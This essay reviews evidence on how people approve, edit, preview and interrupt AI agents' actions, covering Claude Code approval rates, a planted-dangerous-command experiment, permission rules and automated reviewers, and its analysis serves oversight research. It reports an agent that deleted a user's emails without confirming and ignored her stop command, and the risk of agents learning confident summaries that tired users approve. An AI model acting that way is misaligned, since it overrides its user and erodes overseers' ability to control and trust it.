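When Claude Code asks for permission, users almost always grant it. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and later 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests many users approve requests without reading them. But users might also approve because they have good reason to trust the agent, or because most requests are harmless.

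Some evidence suggests that trust can be well founded. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff may have intervened less because the agent had improved, but they also know far more about it than most users do.

However, an experiment shows that people often miss dangerous requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. If the others were reading the prompts, they trusted the agent far too much.

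Approving prompts without reading them can be reasonable when danger is rare. Suppose that 1 prompt in 10,000 would cause $1,000 of damage. Reading every prompt then prevents an average loss of at most 10 cents per prompt, the cost of five seconds of a developer's time at $72 an hour. A developer who needs longer than that to understand a command would lose more by reading it than by approving it unread. The calculation changes if the damage could be $1 million, and users may not know how much damage is possible.

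The experiment also gives some evidence that habit leads people to approve dangerous commands. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after they had seen at least 50 prompts, though the testers who got that far may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest. If all of them had stayed as alert as they were early on, they would have caught about 180 dangerous commands instead of 143, and around 870 would still have got through. Most of the misses therefore had little to do with the length of the session. Habit could still matter more than this suggests, because the testers may already have been used to clicking "approve" in other software, and people who use an agent every day see far more prompts than the testers did.

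Real users might do better than the testers, who were not working on their own code and faced no harm if they approved the command. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, and the case for doing so is stronger if people perform badly. Willison (2026), an independent developer, comments on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* and accepts that confirmation fatigue is real. But he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim to have stopped attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

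Harmless prompts alone could explain much of the 97% approval rate. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Cursor, which makes a rival coding agent, reports that its automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. If about 3% of Claude Code's prompts should be refused, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. The comparison is rough because Cursor's reviewer examines only some actions and may block harmless ones or miss dangerous ones.

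Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual actions, so they don't just approve whatever appears on the screen. But rejecting a plan may only mean that the user would prefer a different approach, and in *Plan-Then-Execute* people trusted faulty plans about as often as correct ones.

### What an approval rate can show

The 97% figure can't settle how well users judge the agent's requests, because it combines the requests they should have approved with those they shouldn't have. Suppose that a share r of requests is dangerous, that a user refuses a share h of the dangerous ones, and that the user also refuses a share f of the harmless ones. Then

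refusal rate = rh + (1 − r)f.

A 3% refusal rate fits many combinations of these values. Each of the invented users below approves 970 of 1,000 requests:

| User | Dangerous requests | Dangerous but approved | Harmless but refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every request correctly | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses 30 requests at random | 30 | about 29 | about 29 |
| Misses most of the danger | 200 | 170 | 0 |
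| Is slightly too cautious | 2 | 0 | 28 |

A company that recorded only approvals could not tell these users apart, even though the first has perfectly calibrated reliance and the third lets 170 dangerous actions through.

The share of dangerous requests that people catch can be used to calculate only an upper limit on how many requests are dangerous. If real users refused 13.6% of dangerous requests, as the testers did, an overall refusal rate of 3% would mean that at most 22% of requests were dangerous (0.03 / 0.136). The true share could be anywhere from almost none to that limit. To estimate it, someone has to examine a sample of the requests and decide which ones the user should have refused.

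The approval rate also changes with the mix of requests, even if people's judgement stays the same. Yan's participants allowed 94% of the required actions and 40% of the unrequested ones. At those rates, they would approve 67% of all actions if half were unrequested and 91% if one in 20 were. The rise from 93% to 97% in Claude Code could therefore have happened because users became more careless or because the agent made fewer bad requests.

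Users' settings also affect which actions lead to a request for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These commands and sessions produce few prompts, so the 97% approval rate covers only the remaining requests. The settings probably remove many routine approvals, which makes the rate more surprising. But the data also exclude people who disliked the agent's requests and stopped using the product, and they would have lowered the rate.

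Approval rates for each kind of action would be more useful. If users approved 99% of requests to read files and 80% of requests to delete them, they would at least be responding to the possible loss. To find out whether users also respond to the agent's mistakes, Anthropic would need to compare approval rates for correct and incorrect requests of the same kind, such as deleting a temporary file and deleting the only copy of a customer list.

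### Whether people delegate more than they say

Half of Australians would not let an agent do anything unchecked, while experienced Claude Code users let it run without approval in more than 40% of sessions. This difference doesn't necessarily show that people are cautious in surveys and careless in practice, because the polls cover the general public and the coding records cover people who have chosen to use an agent hundreds of times, mostly for work that is easy to undo.

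For shopping, the share of Australians who say they would let an AI agent act for them is close to the share who say they have used one. *As AI moves from advice to authority who defines its limits*, a report by the consultancy EY, found that just over 7% had used an agent to buy products in the previous six months. In Conjointly's poll, 7% would let an agent make a purchase without approval. For tasks in general, fewer people seem to have let AI act unsupervised than say they would. Half of Australians would allow at least one of Conjointly's ten tasks without checking, but only 14% in EY's survey had used AI that acted for them without human intervention. Some may not have had access to a suitable agent, or any use for one. EY's figures are also self-reported, and respondents may differ on whether approving a purchase with one tap counts as intervention.

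Evidence from software work gives more reason to suspect that people overstate their caution. Nearly half of the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they read permission requests carefully, but fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command. However, the two groups were different people, and the practitioners were describing their own projects. A fairer test would be to ask Claude Code users which actions they want to approve each time, then check whether they had switched off the prompts for those actions.

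## Designs that let users take back control

Besides asking for approval, an assistant can let the user edit its plan, choose between options, interrupt it or undo what it did. All of these take some of the user's attention, so designers have to decide when the assistant should ask for it. They also have to decide how much control to offer, and users sometimes want surprisingly little.

### Acting, asking or waiting

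In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed a rule for when a program should ask the user before acting. His example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and helped schedule the meetings mentioned in it. LookOut estimated how likely the user was to want this help, then acted, asked or did nothing, depending on which had the highest expected value.

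The terms of the delegation model can express this rule. Let p now be the probability that the user wants the action and c the cost of answering a question, with B still the benefit and L the loss. If users always answer correctly, the three options are worth:

- acting: pB − (1 − p)L
- asking: pB − c
- waiting: 0

The assistant should wait if p is below c/B, act if p is above 1 − c/L, and ask in between. With the earlier figures for the card payment (B = 2, L = 198, c = 0.5), it should ask when p is between 25% and 99.75%. For the alarm, where L is 2, it should ask only when p is between 25% and 75%. An assistant that is 90% sure what the user wants should set the alarm but ask about the payment.

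Asking users is much less useful if they don't think about their answers. If a user approves half of the payments they don't want, asking is the best option only when p is between about 98.5% and 99.5%. Below that range, the assistant should leave the payment to the user.

Zhou and colleagues point out that Horvitz's rule covers single decisions, whereas the steps of an agent's task depend on one another. If the agent opens last month's bill by mistake, every later question will be about the wrong amount.

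### Small adjustments

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) studied how much control people need before they will use an imperfect algorithm. Participants forecast the percentiles of 20 school students on a maths test and earned more for accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

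In one experiment, 32% of participants chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. This rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could change half of the forecasts by any amount. In a second experiment, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust its forecasts, and about 70% chose it when they could adjust them by only 2 percentiles.

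Being able to adjust forecasts by 2 percentiles does little to correct a model that is typically off by 17.5, so people must have valued the option for some reason other than fixing the model's mistakes. Having the option still improved their forecasts, because the model was more accurate than they were. If the model had been less accurate than its users, the same option might have led them to over-rely on it.

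### Editing the plan

The earliest chance to take control is before the agent acts. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that shows the user a numbered plan in plain language for every task. The user can rewrite the steps or type a correction, and the agent starts only when the user accepts the plan.

Letting users edit an agent's plan before it acts can catch misunderstandings with little effort. For example, if the agent plans to search Amazon for a laptop charger, a user who knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells it can change the plan in seconds. In one study, seven of 12 participants edited plans to add preferences like this, which the agent couldn't have known. Participants in the study by He et al. had the harder task of finding faults in the agent's procedure, and their edits made some plans worse.

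Reading a plan also takes effort. Five of the 12 participants found Magentic-UI's plans wordy or thought that a single step combined too many things. And a plan can't show problems that arise later. For example, a user might approve the step "Pay the balance from the current account", and the assistant might then find too little money in the account.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) is a document editor for researchers in which each step of a plan is assigned to either the user or the agent. After some steps are done, users can return to the plan, correct a step's result, such as by adding a paper the agent missed, and continue from there. In a lab study, 16 researchers found Cocoa easier to steer than a chat assistant and no harder to use. Seven others used it in their own work for a week and valued being able to divide up the steps. These results are about steering the agent, not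 catching its mistakes, which is harder to show.

### Setting permissions by type of action

A user can also decide in advance what the agent may do. Before the simulated day began in Yan's experiment, one group of 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

A "never" rule can stop unwanted actions even when the user is asleep and requires no further attention, but it blocks correct payments along with incorrect ones. An "ask" rule takes much more attention because the user must decide each time. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two unrequested actions and no required ones, but participants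 couldn't have known this when they chose their rules.

The software also has to recognise which rule applies. Yan separately tested a language model that sorted agents' tools by type and found that a "never" rule would have failed to stop 14% of the tools it was meant to cover. Someone who has banned an agent from deleting anything may therefore be less protected than they think. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the usual failure rate may be lower.

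### Previewing an action

A preview shows the user a specific action before it happens, such as a payment of $640 from the current account to a particular card. The user can then catch a wrong amount, account or recipient, provided the preview includes that detail. Reading the preview takes a few seconds, and the action is delayed if the user is away. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a legal analysis, suggests reducing the delay by having the agent carry on with any steps that don't depend on the user's answer.

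Most systems preview only some actions. Magentic-UI's developers label each kind of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always triggers a prompt and scrolling never does. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, a language model determines whether a prompt appears. Participants wanted prompts for payments and for sending emails, but half thought adding something to a shopping cart didn't need one.

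Four participants also wanted an option besides approving and refusing. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly recommends letting users reject one action without rejecting the agent's whole approach. Someone who refuses a $640 payment may still want the agent to pay the bill from another account.

Asking for confirmation doesn't necessarily make people trust an assistant more. Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing automation and control*, randomly assigned employed adults to one of two versions of a German-language chatbot that helped them apply for a business trip. One version carried out functions automatically once it had enough information, and the other asked the user to confirm first. The abstract reports 451 participants, while the results cover 462.

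Participants rated their trust in the chatbot, their autonomy, and how transparent, easy to use and useful it was. Taken together, the five ratings differed slightly between the versions (p = 0.047), and the version accounted for about 2% of the variation. But none of the ratings, including trust and autonomy, differed significantly on its own.

Students in the OpenClaw study by Pochampally and colleagues, by contrast, strongly wanted to approve an email before the agent sent it. The findings may differ because each German participant saw only one version of the chatbot, so people with the automatic version may not have noticed that a step was missing. A trip application that they had just dictated is also less likely to surprise them than an email composed by an agent. The German experiment compared perceptions, so it doesn't show whether confirming helped anyone catch a mistake.

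### Pausing for the user's choice

Previews don't help much if the user doesn't know the alternatives. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind or low-vision user who asked an agent for the cheapest sparkling water. Several products had the same price, and the agent picked one without mentioning that the others had different flavours or better ratings. A preview would have shown only the product the agent had picked.

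The agent Morae checks at each step whether the user's request leaves a choice open. If so, it stops and presents the options. Its developers tested it with 10 blind or low-vision people, who made an average of 4.0 choices that matched their preferences with Morae, compared with 3.0 with OpenAI's Operator agent. They also completed more tasks with Morae (5.5 compared with 3.9), but tasks took longer, averaging 129 seconds compared with 87 for Operator.

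Morae often misjudged when to pause. In a separate test on 256 tasks, it paused at about 70% of the points where it should have, and about 40% of its pauses were wrong or unnecessary. It beat Operator on tasks that needed a pause (66% success compared with 51%) but did worse on those that didn't (45% compared with 56%). Unnecessary pauses may explain part of that gap, although Operator was also trained specifically to use websites. Current agents would complete more of these tasks, but they still have to decide which choices to leave to the user.

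An agent can also pause to let the user check its work. Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise simulated agents that either paused at calculated points or asked for a check only at the end. The pauses reduced the average time to complete a task correctly from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them. They shortened that time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early but lengthened it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Six of every seven trials contained an error, so users had far more to catch than they would with a reliable agent.

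### Interrupting and undoing

Users can also step in without waiting for the agent to ask. Magentic-UI shows its web browser on the screen, and the user can pause the agent, click on things directly and then hand back control. Users can catch almost any visible mistake this way, such as a search on the wrong website, but only if they are watching. As one participant said, watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

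Six of the eight people in Zhou and colleagues' earlier interviews said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take over. The stop command also has to work. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting emails from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

With an undo feature, the user has to act only after something has gone wrong. Undoing can reverse mistakes that the user notices in time, but not a payment that a fraudster has already withdrawn. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that stop switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that take irreversible actions. A delay can sometimes give the user time to cancel such an action. For example, if the assistant schedules a payment for the next morning, the user has the evening to cancel it.

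Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. This reduces the number of decisions the user has to make, but an incorrect payment will go through if the user is away. An approval prompt would hold any payment, even a correct one, until the user responded. A ten-second countdown is therefore best for actions the user can still undo afterwards.

### Comfort or calibration

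These controls might make people more comfortable delegating or help them tell good work from bad. Dietvorst and colleagues' results mainly support the first possibility, since people became much more willing to use the model even though they had no real chance to correct it.

Yan's participants also reported feeling highly in control whether they had to approve every action, had to approve only those a model flagged, or set their own rules. Yet those who set their own rules blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who had to approve every action. Participants' sense of control was therefore a poor guide to how many unrequested actions they blocked. Some may have been happy for the agent to do more than they had asked, in which case allowing an unrequested action wasn't a mistake.

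One Magentic-UI user felt able to leave several tasks running "just because it looks like a lot of safeguards have been implemented". The same user noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but trusted the result anyway, and the safeguards couldn't make up for ignoring that warning sign.

Control can improve results when the user knows something the agent doesn't. Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 162 difficult research questions, with a language model simulating the user. The agent answered 30% correctly alone and 52% when it could consult a simulated user that had a human-written plan for solving each question. It asked for help in only 10% of tasks, though the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agent gave none. Few real users would have such a plan, but they do know what flavour of water they like and which account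 they want to use, which may be why Morae's pauses helped.

A control can also lead people to delegate more without making them better at judging when the assistant is right. If people with an undo button accept more of the assistant's work, whether it is right or wrong, their calibration hasn't improved. They may still be acting sensibly, because a mistake they can undo does less harm.

### Help that adapts to trust

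Another approach is to change the help that users get when they trust the assistant too much or too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust* with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from descriptions of their symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

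When doctors had no extra help, their trust strongly affected how they responded to the AI. In cases where they initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI give reasons for its recommendation when users' trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced over-reliance and under-reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses when trust was high also reduced over-reliance. Pauses did not reduce under-reliance, perhaps because people who distrust an assistant need a reason to accept its advice, which extra time alone doesn't provide.

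This is better evidence of improved reliance than a feeling of control, since it measures whether people followed the right advice. But the system responded to the user's trust, not to whether the current recommendation was correct, so it could show a highly trusting user an argument against good advice. Participants also had to report their trust after every problem, because the researchers couldn't infer it accurately enough from behaviour, and few people would do that every time an assistant paid a bill.

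### Three triggers for one payment

Designers also have to decide what should trigger a request for the user's attention. The trigger could be the user's own sense of risk, the assistant's estimate that it may be wrong, or a fixed rule for that type of action.

Suppose an assistant has to pay a credit card bill by Friday, with a balance of $640 and a minimum payment of $25. With the first trigger, the user glances at each notification and steps in only if a payment seems risky. With the second, the assistant asks the user only when it is unsure, and with the third, it asks before every payment.

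| Mistake | User's perceived risk | Assistant's own estimate | Fixed rule for payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $25 instead of $640 | Missed, because $25 seems harmless | Missed if the assistant is sure it has the right amount | Caught if the user remembers the balance |
| Takes $640 from an account holding $300 | Caught if the amount makes the user check the account | Caught if the assistant is unsure which account to use | Caught if the preview shows the account's balance |
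| Pays a fraudster who sent a fake bill | Missed if the bill looks familiar | Missed if the bill convinces the assistant | Caught only if the user spots the wrong payee |
| Wrongly concludes that the bill is already paid | Missed, because there is no notification | Missed if the assistant is sure | Missed, because there is no payment to approve |

Perceived risk works best as a trigger for checking when mistakes look frightening. Zhou and colleagues' participants thought shopping was trivial and expected to check it less, although agents often failed at it. In the simulation, the shopping agent got 87.5% of steps right, the lowest rate of the three tasks. A trigger based on perceived risk would have reduced checking on the task whose steps were most likely to fail.

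The assistant's estimate doesn't depend on the user's attention or mood, but it misses mistakes the assistant is confident about. Morae failed to pause at about 30% of the points where it should have. In Yan's experiment, by contrast, a separate model reviewed each action and flagged all seven unrequested actions and only three of the 11 required ones. Participants who received the resulting prompts still approved 46% of the unrequested actions.

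A fixed rule produces a prompt for three of the four mistakes in the table, however confident the assistant or the user is. But if the assistant gets 2 payments in 100 wrong, the user also sees 49 correct payments for every wrong one. None of the triggers catches the forgotten bill, which needs a different kind of rule, such as a warning on Thursday if no payment has reached the card.

Yan's experiment is the closest to a direct comparison, though it didn't test perceived risk as a trigger:

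| Design | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Approve actions flagged by a model | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Set rules by type of action | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People in every group completed nearly all of the required actions. The rules did badly mainly because people approved 67% of the unrequested actions that their own "ask" rules sent back to them, a higher rate than in the other groups. Yan can't say why, but participants may have felt they had already been careful by setting the rules themselves, or they may have expected the software to block anything dangerous. The difference from approving every action was statistically reliable, but the difference from model review was not after correction for multiple tests.

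For payments, the triggers work better in combination. A fixed rule can require approval for any new payee and for any amount other than the full balance. The assistant can add a question when it is unsure, and users can ask for more prompts when they feel uneasy. Feeling safe should not remove a prompt, because a user who feels safe about a $25 payment can miss the first mistake.

### Fewer interruptions at Cursor

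Cursor's automatic reviewer is a commercial example of combining rules with a model's judgement. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that fixed rules and a restricted environment handle many of the coding agent's actions, and a small model reviews those that depend on context. If the model blocks an action, it first sends its reasons to the agent, which can look for a safer way to continue. The user sees a prompt only if that doesn't resolve the problem.

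Besides the 4% block rate mentioned earlier, the company reports that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. These percentages are hard to compare because some count actions and others count chats. If each chat had only two reviewed actions and every block interrupted the user, a 4% block rate would interrupt about 8% of chats. The 7% figure therefore doesn't show how often the agent found a safer route by itself.

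Fewer interruptions are a benefit if people read the remaining prompts more carefully. But Gomes and McPeak don't report how many harmful actions the reviewer lets through, which matters because a reviewer that approved everything would also cause no interruptions. The company also has an interest in presenting its product as both safe and convenient.

### When users can't use their controls

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that a right to intervene may give users little control in practice. Agents produce plans, logs and results faster than people can review them. Interfaces show what the system is set up to report, which may not be what users need to judge it. People who let an agent do their work also get less practice at it, so they become worse at spotting the agent's mistakes.

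They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that tired users approve quickly. The user may also get the blame. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a legal scholar's warning that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", responsible for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing.

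*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a more detailed list of what people need to intervene. They must understand the situation correctly, have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and have an intervention available that is worth the time and effort. For example, a user who gets a payment prompt while driving has no time to read it, even though they have the authority to refuse it.

The argument about declining skills is less convincing for household tasks than for professional ones. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from jobs that require expertise or activities such as writing essays. Someone who pays two bills a month is unlikely to forget how to recognise the right amount or to get tired of approving payments. They are more likely to lack information, such as which account the assistant will use.

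Better interfaces could supply this information. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) says interfaces should show people what they need to decide whether and how to intervene, and what effect intervening would have. For a payment, this could mean showing the amount next to the full balance, the money left in the account and the latest time to cancel. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary but argue that they aren't enough, because people rarely study explanations closely and can become more trusting just because one is provided.

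A stronger reply is that designers can rely less on the user's attention. They can limit how much an agent may spend, delay payments to new recipients and have separate software compare each payment with the bill. These protections still work when the user is tired, and they let designers save questions for things users know best, such as whether they want to pay the full balance this month. This reply is weaker for work that users couldn't have done themselves, like the employee-turnover models in Ma and colleagues' study. Neither a spending limit nor a question about preferences would reveal that a model was useless, so that kind of work needs a reviewer who understands it.

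Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting mistakes to see whether people catch them. A payment app could occasionally show a wrong amount and cancel the payment if the user approved it. This would measure whether the user checks payments before approving them, which a record of approvals can't do. The researchers warn that such monitoring can turn into surveillance at work, and some users would find it annoying at home. But if a user approved three planted mistakes in a row, that would be a good reason for the app to stop relying on prompts and lower the spending limit.
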